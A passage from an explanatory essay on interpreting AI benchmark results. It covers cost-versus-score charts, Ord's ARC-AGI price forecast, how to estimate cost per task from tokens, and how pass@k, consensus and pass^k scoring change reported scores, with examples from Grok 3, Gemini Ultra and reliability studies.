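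So a straight line does not show that a model is reasoning well. Ord guessed that o1 beat brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop, but pointed out that OpenAI's chart provided little evidence either way. ARC Prize was more confident about o3, arguing that no amount of extra compute would have got such results from GPT-4, which had scored close to zero on the same benchmark. That is a good reason to think o3 was better than GPT-4, but it doesn't show how much better o3 was than o1.

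As a last step, Ord converted the cost gap into time. The more expensive o3 setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, a thousand times the $3 Ord estimated for paying an untrained person to solve one. Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, while the price of computing fell by a factor of about 1.4. Together, these reduce costs roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would take about five years to close, since 4⁵ = 1,024.

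On this view, o3 was an early look at what the same money would buy in 2030, not three months of progress since o1. Ord acknowledged that Epoch AI's rate was uncertain and might be wrong for inference because it described training. Ord's best guess was that AI systems would take years, but fewer than six, to beat o3's 88% at human-level cost.

### What happened to the price

It took less than two. The table compares the cost of matching o3's score with what a fourfold yearly fall would have produced.

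| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | Cost if prices fell fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 87.5% | $4,560 | $4,560 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | $1,140 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | about $490 |

In a statement that Willison quoted, ARC Prize announced the GPT-5.2 Pro result as an efficiency improvement of about 390 times in one year. Google had already come close with a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which matched o3's 87.5% at an estimated $44.26 per task, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

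The figure of 390 depends on ARC Prize's guess about o3's price. The fall would be about 260-fold with the original estimate of $3,000 and about 2,600-fold with the March estimate of $30,000. All three figures are much larger than fourfold.

GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice as much as a person. Claude Opus 4.8 cost less than a person in 2026, scoring 91.5% for 91 cents. Then ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reported a score of 89.0% for two cents, from a model dated July 31, 2026. The cost had fallen by a factor of roughly 200,000 in the 19 months since the o3 preview. Ord's guess of "less than 6 years" was technically correct, but the fourfold rate and the date of 2030 were badly wrong.

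The formula suggests one reason. When b is small, raising the score with more compute is expensive, but a slightly better model reaches the same score at a much lower cost. For o3, b is 5.3, so cutting the cost of a given score a thousandfold requires raising the whole line by about 16 points (3 × 5.3). On a line this flat, a large cost gap can correspond to a fairly small gap in ability, whereas Ord treated the thousandfold gap as a sign that cheap performance at this level was far off.

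Another possible explanation is that developers got better at this particular test. ARC-AGI-1 has public training puzzles, and ARC Prize thought even the released o3 probably had some indirect exposure to them. If so, the price of solving these puzzles fell faster than the price of reasoning in general.

The rapid fall in cost was not limited to ARC-AGI-1. It also occurred on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, although the two tests come from the same family. In April 2025 the released o3 scored 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at medium effort, for $2.52 per task. DeepSeek's model scored 61.4% for $0.04. ARC Prize's competitions limit the computing power that contestants can use, so an entrant can't buy a higher score. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3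 Agents*, reported 87.22% from a system that ran for twelve hours on four L4 graphics processors, a modest type of AI chip. The 24% was on the private puzzles and the 87.22% was on the public leaderboard, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large would be hard to explain by the choice of puzzles alone.

Although the forecast failed, Ord was right that the original chart contained no fair comparison between o1 and o3, and the prices of later models can't provide one.

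### When a log axis, or a high price, makes sense

A log cost axis is often justified. ARC-AGI-1 results now range from $0.02 to $4,560 per task. On a linear axis 20 centimetres long, GPT-5.2 Pro would be half a millimetre from the left edge, with every cheaper system squeezed into that gap. A log axis also makes it easy to compare how fast prices are falling at the expensive and cheap ends of the chart. Ord accepts that such charts are sometimes necessary, but it is a mistake to read them as if the axis were linear.

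High costs can also be worth paying. Each additional puzzle that o3 solved at its more expensive setting cost about $38,400. That is absurd for a puzzle a person will do for $5, but cheap for a task where success is worth a million dollars. An expensive answer can be especially worth buying if it only has to be found once, as with a mathematical proof or a serious security flaw. To judge whether the extra spending is worthwhile, a buyer can divide the extra cost per task by the extra share of tasks solved, then compare the result with the value of a solved task. The average cost per task isn't enough to make that comparison.

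Expensive results can also show what will soon be cheap. ARC Prize took this view of o3 in December 2024, when it advised readers to plan for such abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". That advice turned out to be a better guide than Ord's calculation.

### What a fair chart shows

A fair chart has numbers on its cost axis and plots each model at several levels of spending, so that readers see a curve and not just its most flattering point. The curves should also overlap in cost. The vertical gap between them then shows how much better one model does for the same money, and the horizontal gap shows how much cheaper it is for the same score.

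ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and connects each model's results at different effort settings. A March 2026 copy of the ARC-AGI-1 version, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize*, has a cost axis labelled from $0.001 to $100, with each mark ten times the last. The leaderboards leave out any system that cost $10,000 or more to run, so o3's 87.5% score is not shown.

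Ord would also like developers to include curves for brute force and for people. The essay's example is a METR chart comparing people with several models on machine learning research tasks as the time allowed increases. The human curve is the steepest, so people gained more from extra time than the models did.

A steeper curve is worth more than a uniform cut in cost. If a developer makes every run ten times cheaper, the curve moves left, but gaining ten more points still multiplies the cost by the same factor as before. If the developer instead doubles the slope b from 10 to 20, gaining ten points multiplies the cost by 3.2 rather than ten. A higher ceiling is also valuable, because it allows scores that the old model could not reach at any price.

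Overlap in cost matters most when the higher-scoring model also costs more, as o3 did. Opus 4.8 at medium effort scored one point higher than GPT-5.2 Pro and cost less than a tenth as much per task. A buyer doesn't need results at equal cost to choose between those two, although the one-point difference in score may be due to chance.

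## Find the compute spent on each task

Many launch charts show scores without showing how much they cost to achieve. A reader has to find the cost in a footnote or an independent tester's measurements, or estimate it from token counts and list prices. Cost and token counts are both proxies for inference compute, used because AI companies rarely publish how much computation goes into an answer.

### What cost per task contains

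The bill for a task includes input tokens (the instructions, files and tool results that the model reads) and output tokens (what it writes). Companies charge for reasoning as output, even if the user sees only the final answer. Some systems run several agents in parallel, and each one adds to the bill, as do failed attempts and retries. Tools such as web search can carry separate fees.

An agent's input is easy to underestimate because the agent calls the model once per step, and each call normally includes everything that came before. If a job takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens, the final text is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model processes 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 100,000 = 2.55 million input tokens.

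Providers reduce this cost by caching, which means storing text the model has already processed and charging less to reuse it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, with 90% off for cached text and a 25% surcharge for storing it. At those prices, the input for the 50-step job costs $25.50 without caching and $3.70 with it.

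### A worked estimate

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing a cost per task for every model on its Intelligence Index, which combines about ten benchmarks. The figure is the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks. Readers can check their own estimates against it.

Take GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. It wrote 27,000 output tokens per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and OpenAI charged $50 per million. So the output cost

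27,000 × $50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1.35.

The published cost was $3.26, so an estimate from output tokens alone is too low by a factor of 2.4. The missing $1.91 probably went almost entirely to input tokens. It would pay for 191,000 of them at full price, or 1.91 million read from the cache.

The factor varies a lot. The table adds GPT-6 Astra's result on an earlier version of the index, from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. It also adds Google's Gemini 4 Argon at its launch price, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*.

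| Model and test | Cost of output | Total cost | Total ÷ output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, earlier index (whole run) | $2,100 | $3,013 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, late September index (per task) | $1.35 | $3.26 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, late September index (per task) | $0.62 | $1.99 | 3.2 |

Suppose a developer reveals only that its model wrote 40,000 tokens per task, at a list price of $20 per million. The output cost $0.80 per task, and these factors put the total between $1.10 and $2.60. That range is based on only three cases, and an agent that takes many steps could easily exceed it. If the developer made several attempts per task but counted the tokens of only one, the estimate has to be multiplied by the number of attempts.

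A model that writes more output tokens can even be cheaper per task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 10–30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol but cost 31% less per task. The list prices were the same, except that OpenAI had raised the discount on cached text from 90% to 95%.

Prices are also an imperfect guide to compute. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at half price, so its cost per task was due to double to $3.98 when the promotion ended, with no change in the computation. On coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol but cost about the same, because OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token. Cost per task is the right measure for readers who want to know what they would pay for a result. Token count is usually better for judging whether a model has become more efficient, though a token from a bigger model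 takes more computation.

### Comparing systems at equal cost

The cost frontier is the best score available at each price. A system is on the frontier if nothing cheaper scores as high and nothing at the same price scores higher. Here are five models on the late September index. The scores of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol are calculated from the gains Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
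|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 52 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Sol (max) | 48 | $1.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 47 | $1.99 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 53 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | $3.26 |

Among these five, only GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon are on the frontier. GPT-6 Astra ties Argon for the highest score but costs 64% more. At Argon's standard price of $3.98, Astra would be on the frontier instead of Argon. A bar chart of the scores would make GPT-6.1 Sol look slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, without showing that it costs less than a quarter as much.

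A model can also lead when every system runs at maximum effort but trail when they all have the same budget. In a hypothetical example, Model A scores 40% at $1 per task and gains 20 points for each tenfold increase in cost. Model B scores 50% at $1 and gains 12 points for each tenfold increase. Its highest effort setting costs only $4 per task.

| Cost per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
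| $1 | 40% | 50% |
| $4 | 52% | 57% |
| $20 | 66% | not available |

A launch chart of each model's best result would correctly show A ahead by nine points, but it wouldn't hold spending constant. With $4 spent on each model, B is ahead by five points, and a buyer has to spend more than $7 on A to beat B's best score. A is still the better choice for someone with a hard problem and $20.

On Artificial Analysis's coding index, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-6.1 Sol by two points when both ran at maximum effort. But Sol scored three points higher at its second-highest setting than at maximum, which put it one point ahead of Astra for less than 15% of the cost.

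Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026, shows how much the choice of price can matter. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives it 61 points at $6.44 per task, against 60 points at $7.76 for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, which is one more point for 17% less money. However, Google was selling Carbon at half price until the end of the month, so on the day Neon came out, Carbon cost about $3.88 per task and Neon cost 66% more. Artificial Analysis said it had used Carbon's full price, so readers could work this out.

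Neon's own effort settings tell a similar story. At the second-highest one, it matched Carbon's 60 for less than $3.88, so its last point cost at least $2.56 more per task. On coding the case for Neon was stronger. It scored 59 at $6.86 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 58 at $12.61 and $15.47. The one-point lead may be noise, but the price difference is too large to dismiss. (Each model ran in its own developer's harness, so these are prices for a model and harness together.)

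The figures in such a comparison should all come from one version of the index. GPT-6 Astra itself did not change, but changes to the tests moved its score from 61 in early September to 53 at the end of the month, and then to 57 in October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5. Its cost per task roughly doubled between the two September versions, from $1.67 to $3.26.

### Longer answers or better ones

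When a new model beats an old one, part of the gain may come from using more compute on each answer. Ord tried to measure that part for reasoning models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This improves the model's answers, but it also teaches the model to reason for much longer.

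In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord used Epoch AI's data to compare two Anthropic models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumed was its starting point. Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of output tokens on a log axis and drew a line through them. The gap between that line and the older model's score, measured at the older model's token count, is the gain from better answers of the same length. The rest of the reasoning model's improvement over the older model is the gain from longer answers.

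| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier tested the new model with its reasoning switched off and attributed about half the gain to training and half to longer answers. Ord objected that even with reasoning off, the new model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so some of the gain they credited to training came from length.

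If Anthropic had improved the starting model in other ways, the true gain from reinforcement learning would be smaller than Ord's figure. Assuming a straight line is harder to justify, but Ord also tried curves that flatten at both ends and still found that longer answers contributed more.

Ord's numbers are good evidence that most of the gain costs money every time someone uses the model, but they don't show that training contributed only 18% of it. The older model might have got little out of 30 times as many tokens, because it lacked the training that taught its successor to use them. In that case, the 28 points needed both the training and the extra spending.

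They also come from one pair of models, when reasoning was new. Ord wrote that it would be even more important to compare successive generations of reasoning models, and some later gains look different. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a news report on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found that the model scored significantly higher on the Intelligence Index than its predecessor while using about as many tokens, so the report credits the improvement mainly to a better model.

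### The rising cost of agents

Two months later, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether the cost of agents had grown even faster than their time horizons, which have grown exponentially. METR measures an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time.

Ord divided the cost of a task at an agent's time horizon by the length of that horizon to get an hourly rate to compare with a human's. Ord read the costs off a METR chart that showed how each agent's horizon grew with spending. He didn't use METR's total spending because METR often keeps paying for tokens long after an agent has stopped improving.

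Every agent on the chart had a "sweet spot", the task length at which its hourly rate was lowest. That lowest rate ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Rates rose steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on tasks of about 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. A task less than three times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much. On tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon, o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time.

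Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, which would mean that METR's trend runs ahead of what people can afford to use. But the chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the OpenAI models' costs from the prices of o1, which Ord suspected were too high. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord later called the result "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

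### Cost as a fraction of human pay

Critics of this argument reply that bigger jobs take more work, and that a person also charges eight times as much for eight hours as for one. They would therefore track the AI's cost as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same task.

Suppose a model does a one-hour job for $3 when an engineer would charge $120, so it costs 2.5% of the human price. If its successor does an eight-hour job, for which the engineer would charge $960, for $24, the cost is eight times higher but still 2.5% of the human price, and developers could repeat that kind of progress many times. If the successor costs $240 for the same job, the share is 25%, and another tenfold rise in that share would make the AI more expensive than the engineer.

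Ord tried to measure this fraction with his hourly rate, so the dispute is partly about the method. The costs on METR's chart are spending limits that apply to every task. To reach a two-hour horizon, an agent has to solve some tasks that take people much longer than two hours, and the limit has to cover those. Dividing that limit by two hours therefore overstates the hourly cost of a typical two-hour task.

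Data from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, support the critics. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares human working time with the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. A task that took people ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens, so tokens per hour of human work stayed level or fell as tasks got longer. The comparison counts only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so it leaves out the tokens used in failed runs. The data suggest that long tasks are not inherently poor value, while Ord's steep curves still describe what happens when someone pushes one model to its limit.

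A newer model can also do the same job at lower cost. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both models, with their safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the costs.

| | Median time | Median cost |
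|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in the headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. The median cost was $168, which is a better guide to what another run would cost. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent five months building the network, a figure some coverage compared with the five hours. Expressing the $168 as a fraction of human pay would require knowing how long human attackers take to get in.

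### Services that combine models

Sometimes a score comes from more than one model. Router software sends each request to whichever model seems suitable, and a fallback model answers when the first model does not. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback" at the top of its index with 60 points, four ahead of Opus 4.8 alone. Artificial Analysis used a similar label for Fable 5.1 in September.

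Whether a combination of models belongs in a ranking beside single models depends on what the ranking is for. Customers buy the whole service, so they have good reason to want its score. But a researcher can't use a combined score to measure how much one model has improved without knowing which model gave each answer. A clear label helps both, but when the routing is hidden, readers will credit the score to the model named on the chart.

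Routing tasks between models can hide costs too. Suppose a service tries every task with a model that costs $0.50 per task and passes the hardest 20% to one that costs $5. The average cost is $0.50 + 0.2 × $5 = $1.50 per task. A developer who counted only the first model's tokens would report $0.50, a third of the actual cost.

A router should also be compared with choosing between the same models at random. Sending a random half of all tasks to GPT-6.1 Sol and the other half to GPT-6 Astra would score about 52.5 on the September index and cost $1.99 per task. A router that picks between those two models is useful only if it scores higher at the same cost.

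### When the budget is too small

A tester can also underestimate a model by stopping it too early. AISI found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the time horizon of the best models on its cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. (This horizon is stricter than METR's because it requires success 80% of the time.) About 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, so a test with a lower limit would have counted them all as tasks the models couldn't do.

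The error is systematic because longer tasks need more tokens. A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first and leaves short ones unaffected. No model with a budget under 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, an AISI simulation that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Newer models also gain more from extra compute than older ones, so a low limit can hide part of the progress between generations.

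More compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Very high limits also waste money on unproductive tokens, as AISI noted in earlier work on choosing a budget. A sensible tester raises the limit until the score stops rising and publishes the whole curve of score against compute. If the score is still rising at the highest limit tested, that score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

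In AISI's hardest test, GPT-5.6 Sol did not break into the network in any attempt, but according to Thesis9, AISI said it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The result shows a large difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models under the same conditions, but it doesn't rule out the older model succeeding under different ones.

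## Find out how many attempts each score allowed

A developer can use extra compute on one long answer or on many separate ones. When there are many answers, the score also depends on how the tester turns them into a single result.

Suppose a model tries a maths problem four times and answers 12, 15, 12 and 9, and the correct answer is 15. Its pass@1 is 25%, since one attempt in four was right. Its pass@4 is 100%, because at least one attempt was right. Consensus scoring (cons@4) gives no credit, because the most common answer, 12, is wrong. Pass^4 also gives no credit, because it requires all four answers to be right. The best-of-4 score depends on which answer the selection rule picks.

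| Score | A task counts as solved if | What a user needs to get the same result |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | a single attempt is correct | nothing extra |
| pass@k | at least one of k attempts is correct | a way to recognise the correct attempt |
| best-of-n | the attempt that a rule selects is correct | a selector that works without the answer key |
| cons@k | the most common of k answers is correct | answers that can match, such as numbers |
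| pass^k | all k attempts are correct | nothing extra |

Having the correct answer, 15, among the four is little help to a user who can't tell which one is right. Consensus scoring avoids that problem but doesn't suit computer programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

Voting works when a model's mistakes are scattered. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and no single wrong answer gets more than 10%, the right one will nearly always win a vote among 64 attempts. If half the attempts give the same wrong answer, that answer will nearly always win, even though 30% are still right.

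### The formula for pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to make five attempts at each task and see whether any succeeds, but the result varies a lot from one run to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper on the coding model Codex, used a steadier method. They made n attempts at each task, with n larger than k, counted the c correct ones and calculated

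pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. The matching formula for pass^k is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), the share of groups in which every attempt is correct.

Here are the scores for one task with 10 attempts, 3 of them correct.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
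|---|---|---|
| pass^2 | 3 ÷ 45 | 7% |
| pass@1 | 3 ÷ 10 | 30% |
| pass@2 | 1 − 21 ÷ 45 | 53% |
| pass@5 | 1 − 21 ÷ 252 | 92% |

The same ten attempts can therefore produce a score of 7% or 92%. A benchmark score is the average of such results over all the tasks.

The shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k underestimates pass@k on average. In this example it gives 83% for pass@5, which would be correct if the model's true success rate were exactly 30%. But three out of ten is only an estimate of the true rate. A model with a true rate of 30% will sometimes get one attempt in ten right and sometimes five. Averaged over all the possible outcomes for that model, the shortcut gives 76%, while the formula from Chen and colleagues gives the correct 83%.

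A reader can't convert pass@k into pass@1 without knowing how the successes are spread across the tasks. Two models can both score 50% on one attempt when one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other has a 50% chance of solving each task.

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 50% | 94% |
| pass^4 | 50% | 6% |

From a pass@k score alone, you can tell only that pass@1 is between that score divided by k and the score itself. For example, if pass@100 is 77.5%, pass@1 could be anywhere from 0.8% to 77.5%.

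### Finding the right answer among many

That 77.5% is a real result from Codex-S, a version of Codex. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems they wrote by hand, and reported three scores.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.7% |
| Best of 100, choosing the attempt with the highest average log-probability | 44.5% |
| Best of 100, choosing an attempt that passes the benchmark's own tests | 77.5% |

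Log-probability measures how likely the model rated each token it wrote, so anyone with access to those figures can use the middle method. The last method is equivalent to pass@100, because it selects answers using the same tests that grade them. Selecting by log-probability gained 6.8 points, about a sixth of the 39.8 that a perfect selector would have gained.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the study that Ord compared with o1, took repeated attempts much further. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems with 10,000 attempts. However, every model in the Pythia family still scored zero on those problems after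 10,000 attempts.

For most models and tasks, the growth roughly followed

pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are both negative numbers fitted to the data. The two SWE-bench Lite scores give a = −1.84 and b = −0.21, which predicts 27% for five attempts. Brown and colleagues measured 29.6%. (That was more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved with one attempt, at about a fifth of the price.) They caution that the formula is less exact than the laws that relate a model's performance to its training compute.

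A program can test every attempt on SWE-bench Lite, but ordinary maths problems have no such checker. Brown and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 of the MATH competition problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then used majority voting and reward models, which are trained to score answers, to pick the final answer. These methods usually missed the correct answers, and their largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems solved.

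Some of those correct answers may also have been luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 6% chance of getting the right one in 64 tries and is almost certain to get it in 10,000. A high pass@k on questions with short answers is weak evidence of ability when k is large.

### Grok 3 and the missing bar

In February 2025, xAI launched two reasoning models, Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini. Its announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reported that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, an exam only a week old. A chart in the post showed both models ahead of o3-mini-high, which Tech Edition (2025) described as OpenAI's best available model.

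OpenAI employees objected that xAI's chart compared the models unevenly. Grok 3's 93.3% was a cons@64 score, meaning that only the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem was graded, while o3-mini-high's score came from single attempts. The chart left out a cons@64 score for o3-mini-high. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the numbers.

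| Model | pass@1 | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82.0% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not shown |

Grok 3 led by 6.7 points when it had 64 attempts and the other model had one, but trailed by 9.3 when each had one. The method also changed the order of xAI's own models, with Grok 3 mini ahead of Grok 3 on a single attempt but behind it with voting.

o3-mini-high's missing score with voting might have been higher than both of xAI's. Voting removed about half of Grok 3 mini's errors and 70% of Grok 3's. If it had removed a similar share of o3-mini-high's errors, the model would have scored between 93% and 96%. This is only a guess, because voting helps some models much more than others.

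Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, replied that the company was copying OpenAI's own practice. OpenAI had published a chart that mixed the two methods, but according to Data Phoenix, it showed o3-mini-high with one attempt beating the older model, o1, with 64. The extra attempts went to the losing model, which makes OpenAI's claim stronger, whereas xAI gave them to the winning model.

xAI didn't hide what it had done. The announcement attached the cons@64 label to the 93.3% and also reported the single-attempt scores, which is how critics could make the comparison so quickly. The labelling was patchy, however. The same paragraph of the post gives Grok 3 mini 95.8% on the previous year's exam without stating a number of attempts.

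Others in the dispute argued that comparing pass@1 scores would also be unfair unless the models had similar compute budgets. They were right that one long attempt can use more compute than several short ones. That is a reason to publish the compute used as well, but it doesn't make it fair to compare a score from 64 attempts with a score from one.

### Gemini Ultra and MMLU

Google had made a similar comparison in December 2023. Its launch post, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Gemini Ultra scored 90.0%, and the experts scored 89.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* pointed out that the post compared this score with GPT-4's 86.4%, which came from a different method.

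Gemini's score used a method labelled CoT@32 (CoT stands for chain of thought). The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer 32 times for each question. If enough of the answers agreed, the most common one counted. Otherwise, the tester used a single answer given without written reasoning. GPT-4's score was labelled 5-shot, which means the model had one attempt at each question after seeing five example questions with their answers, not five attempts.

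The technical report, *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), contains both models' scores with both methods.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT@32 for both | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.8 |
| 5-shot for both | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| Launch post: CoT@32 against 5-shot | 90.04% | 86.4% | +3.6 |

The mismatch made Gemini's lead less than a point larger than it was when both models used 32 samples. The post omitted that GPT-4 won the other equal comparison, and that Gemini with one attempt scored about six points below the human experts.

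Pichai and Hassabis presented the method as a way for Gemini to think more carefully about hard questions. That description has some support, since Gemini gained 6.3 points from the method and GPT-4 gained only 0.9. But customers couldn't use it. *Gemini 1.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, asked when Google would offer the 32-sample method as an option in its chatbot.

The launch post made a fairer comparison than the technical report on another benchmark, MMMU, which consists of college-level questions about images. Gemini Ultra scored 59.4% on one attempt and 62.4% by majority vote over 32 attempts, while GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 56.8% on one attempt. The launch post used the 59.4%. The introduction to the technical report used the 62.4% and reported a lead of more than five points, when the lead on single attempts was 2.6. The report also stated that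 Gemini beat GPT-4V in five of the benchmark's six disciplines. On single attempts it led in four, because it beat GPT-4V in business only with the majority vote.

### Reliability

Pass@k rises with more attempts, but pass^k falls because it requires every attempt to succeed. Pass^k suits work in which every failure matters, such as customer service, where an agent handles the same kind of request all day.

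*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, measured pass^4 on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. With so few attempts, one wrong answer lowers pass^4 sharply. A model that gets five out of six right has a pass@1 of 83% on that question, but its pass^4, the chance that four attempts picked at random from the six are all correct, is C(5, 4) ÷ C(6, 4) = 5 ÷ 15, or 33%.

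The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be consistent, which meant giving 16 correct answers, on all four tries at each of the four variants. The results for single questions make it possible to separate the effect of repeated tries from the effect of the variants.

| What the model had to get right | Average of the top five |
|---|---|
| One question, once | 96.9% |
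| One question, four times | 95.5% |
| Four variants, four times each | 85.8% |

Repeating the same question lowered the best models' scores by only 1.4 points. The rest of the drop came from adding three more questions, any of which a model could get wrong. A model that always gave the same answers and got three of the four variants right in every family would have a pass@1 of 75% and a family score of zero. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall across all 18 models to questions that a model always got wrong and half to questions that it sometimes got right.

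The benchmark also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because it includes only questions that at least one model had failed. Human testers with pen and paper got 90.8% on the final set of original questions, below the best models' scores on one try. Still, the stricter family score separates models that score similarly on one try. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on the family score, although 4.4 points of its shortfall came from refusing to answer.

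The main evidence for agents comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The Princeton group ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, GAIA, which tests general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Over 24 months, accuracy rose rapidly but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate progress on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others, even when the researchers turned off the models' deliberate randomness where possible.

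The overall reliability score covers repeated attempts, how well an agent copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. The score for repeated attempts is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, one that succeeds in four out of five runs gets 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five gets 0.04.

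This keeps consistency separate from accuracy, as Rabanser and colleagues intended, but it means that an agent's consistency can fall as the agent improves. An agent that goes from zero successes in five attempts to three has become more useful, but its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another explanation, that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task.

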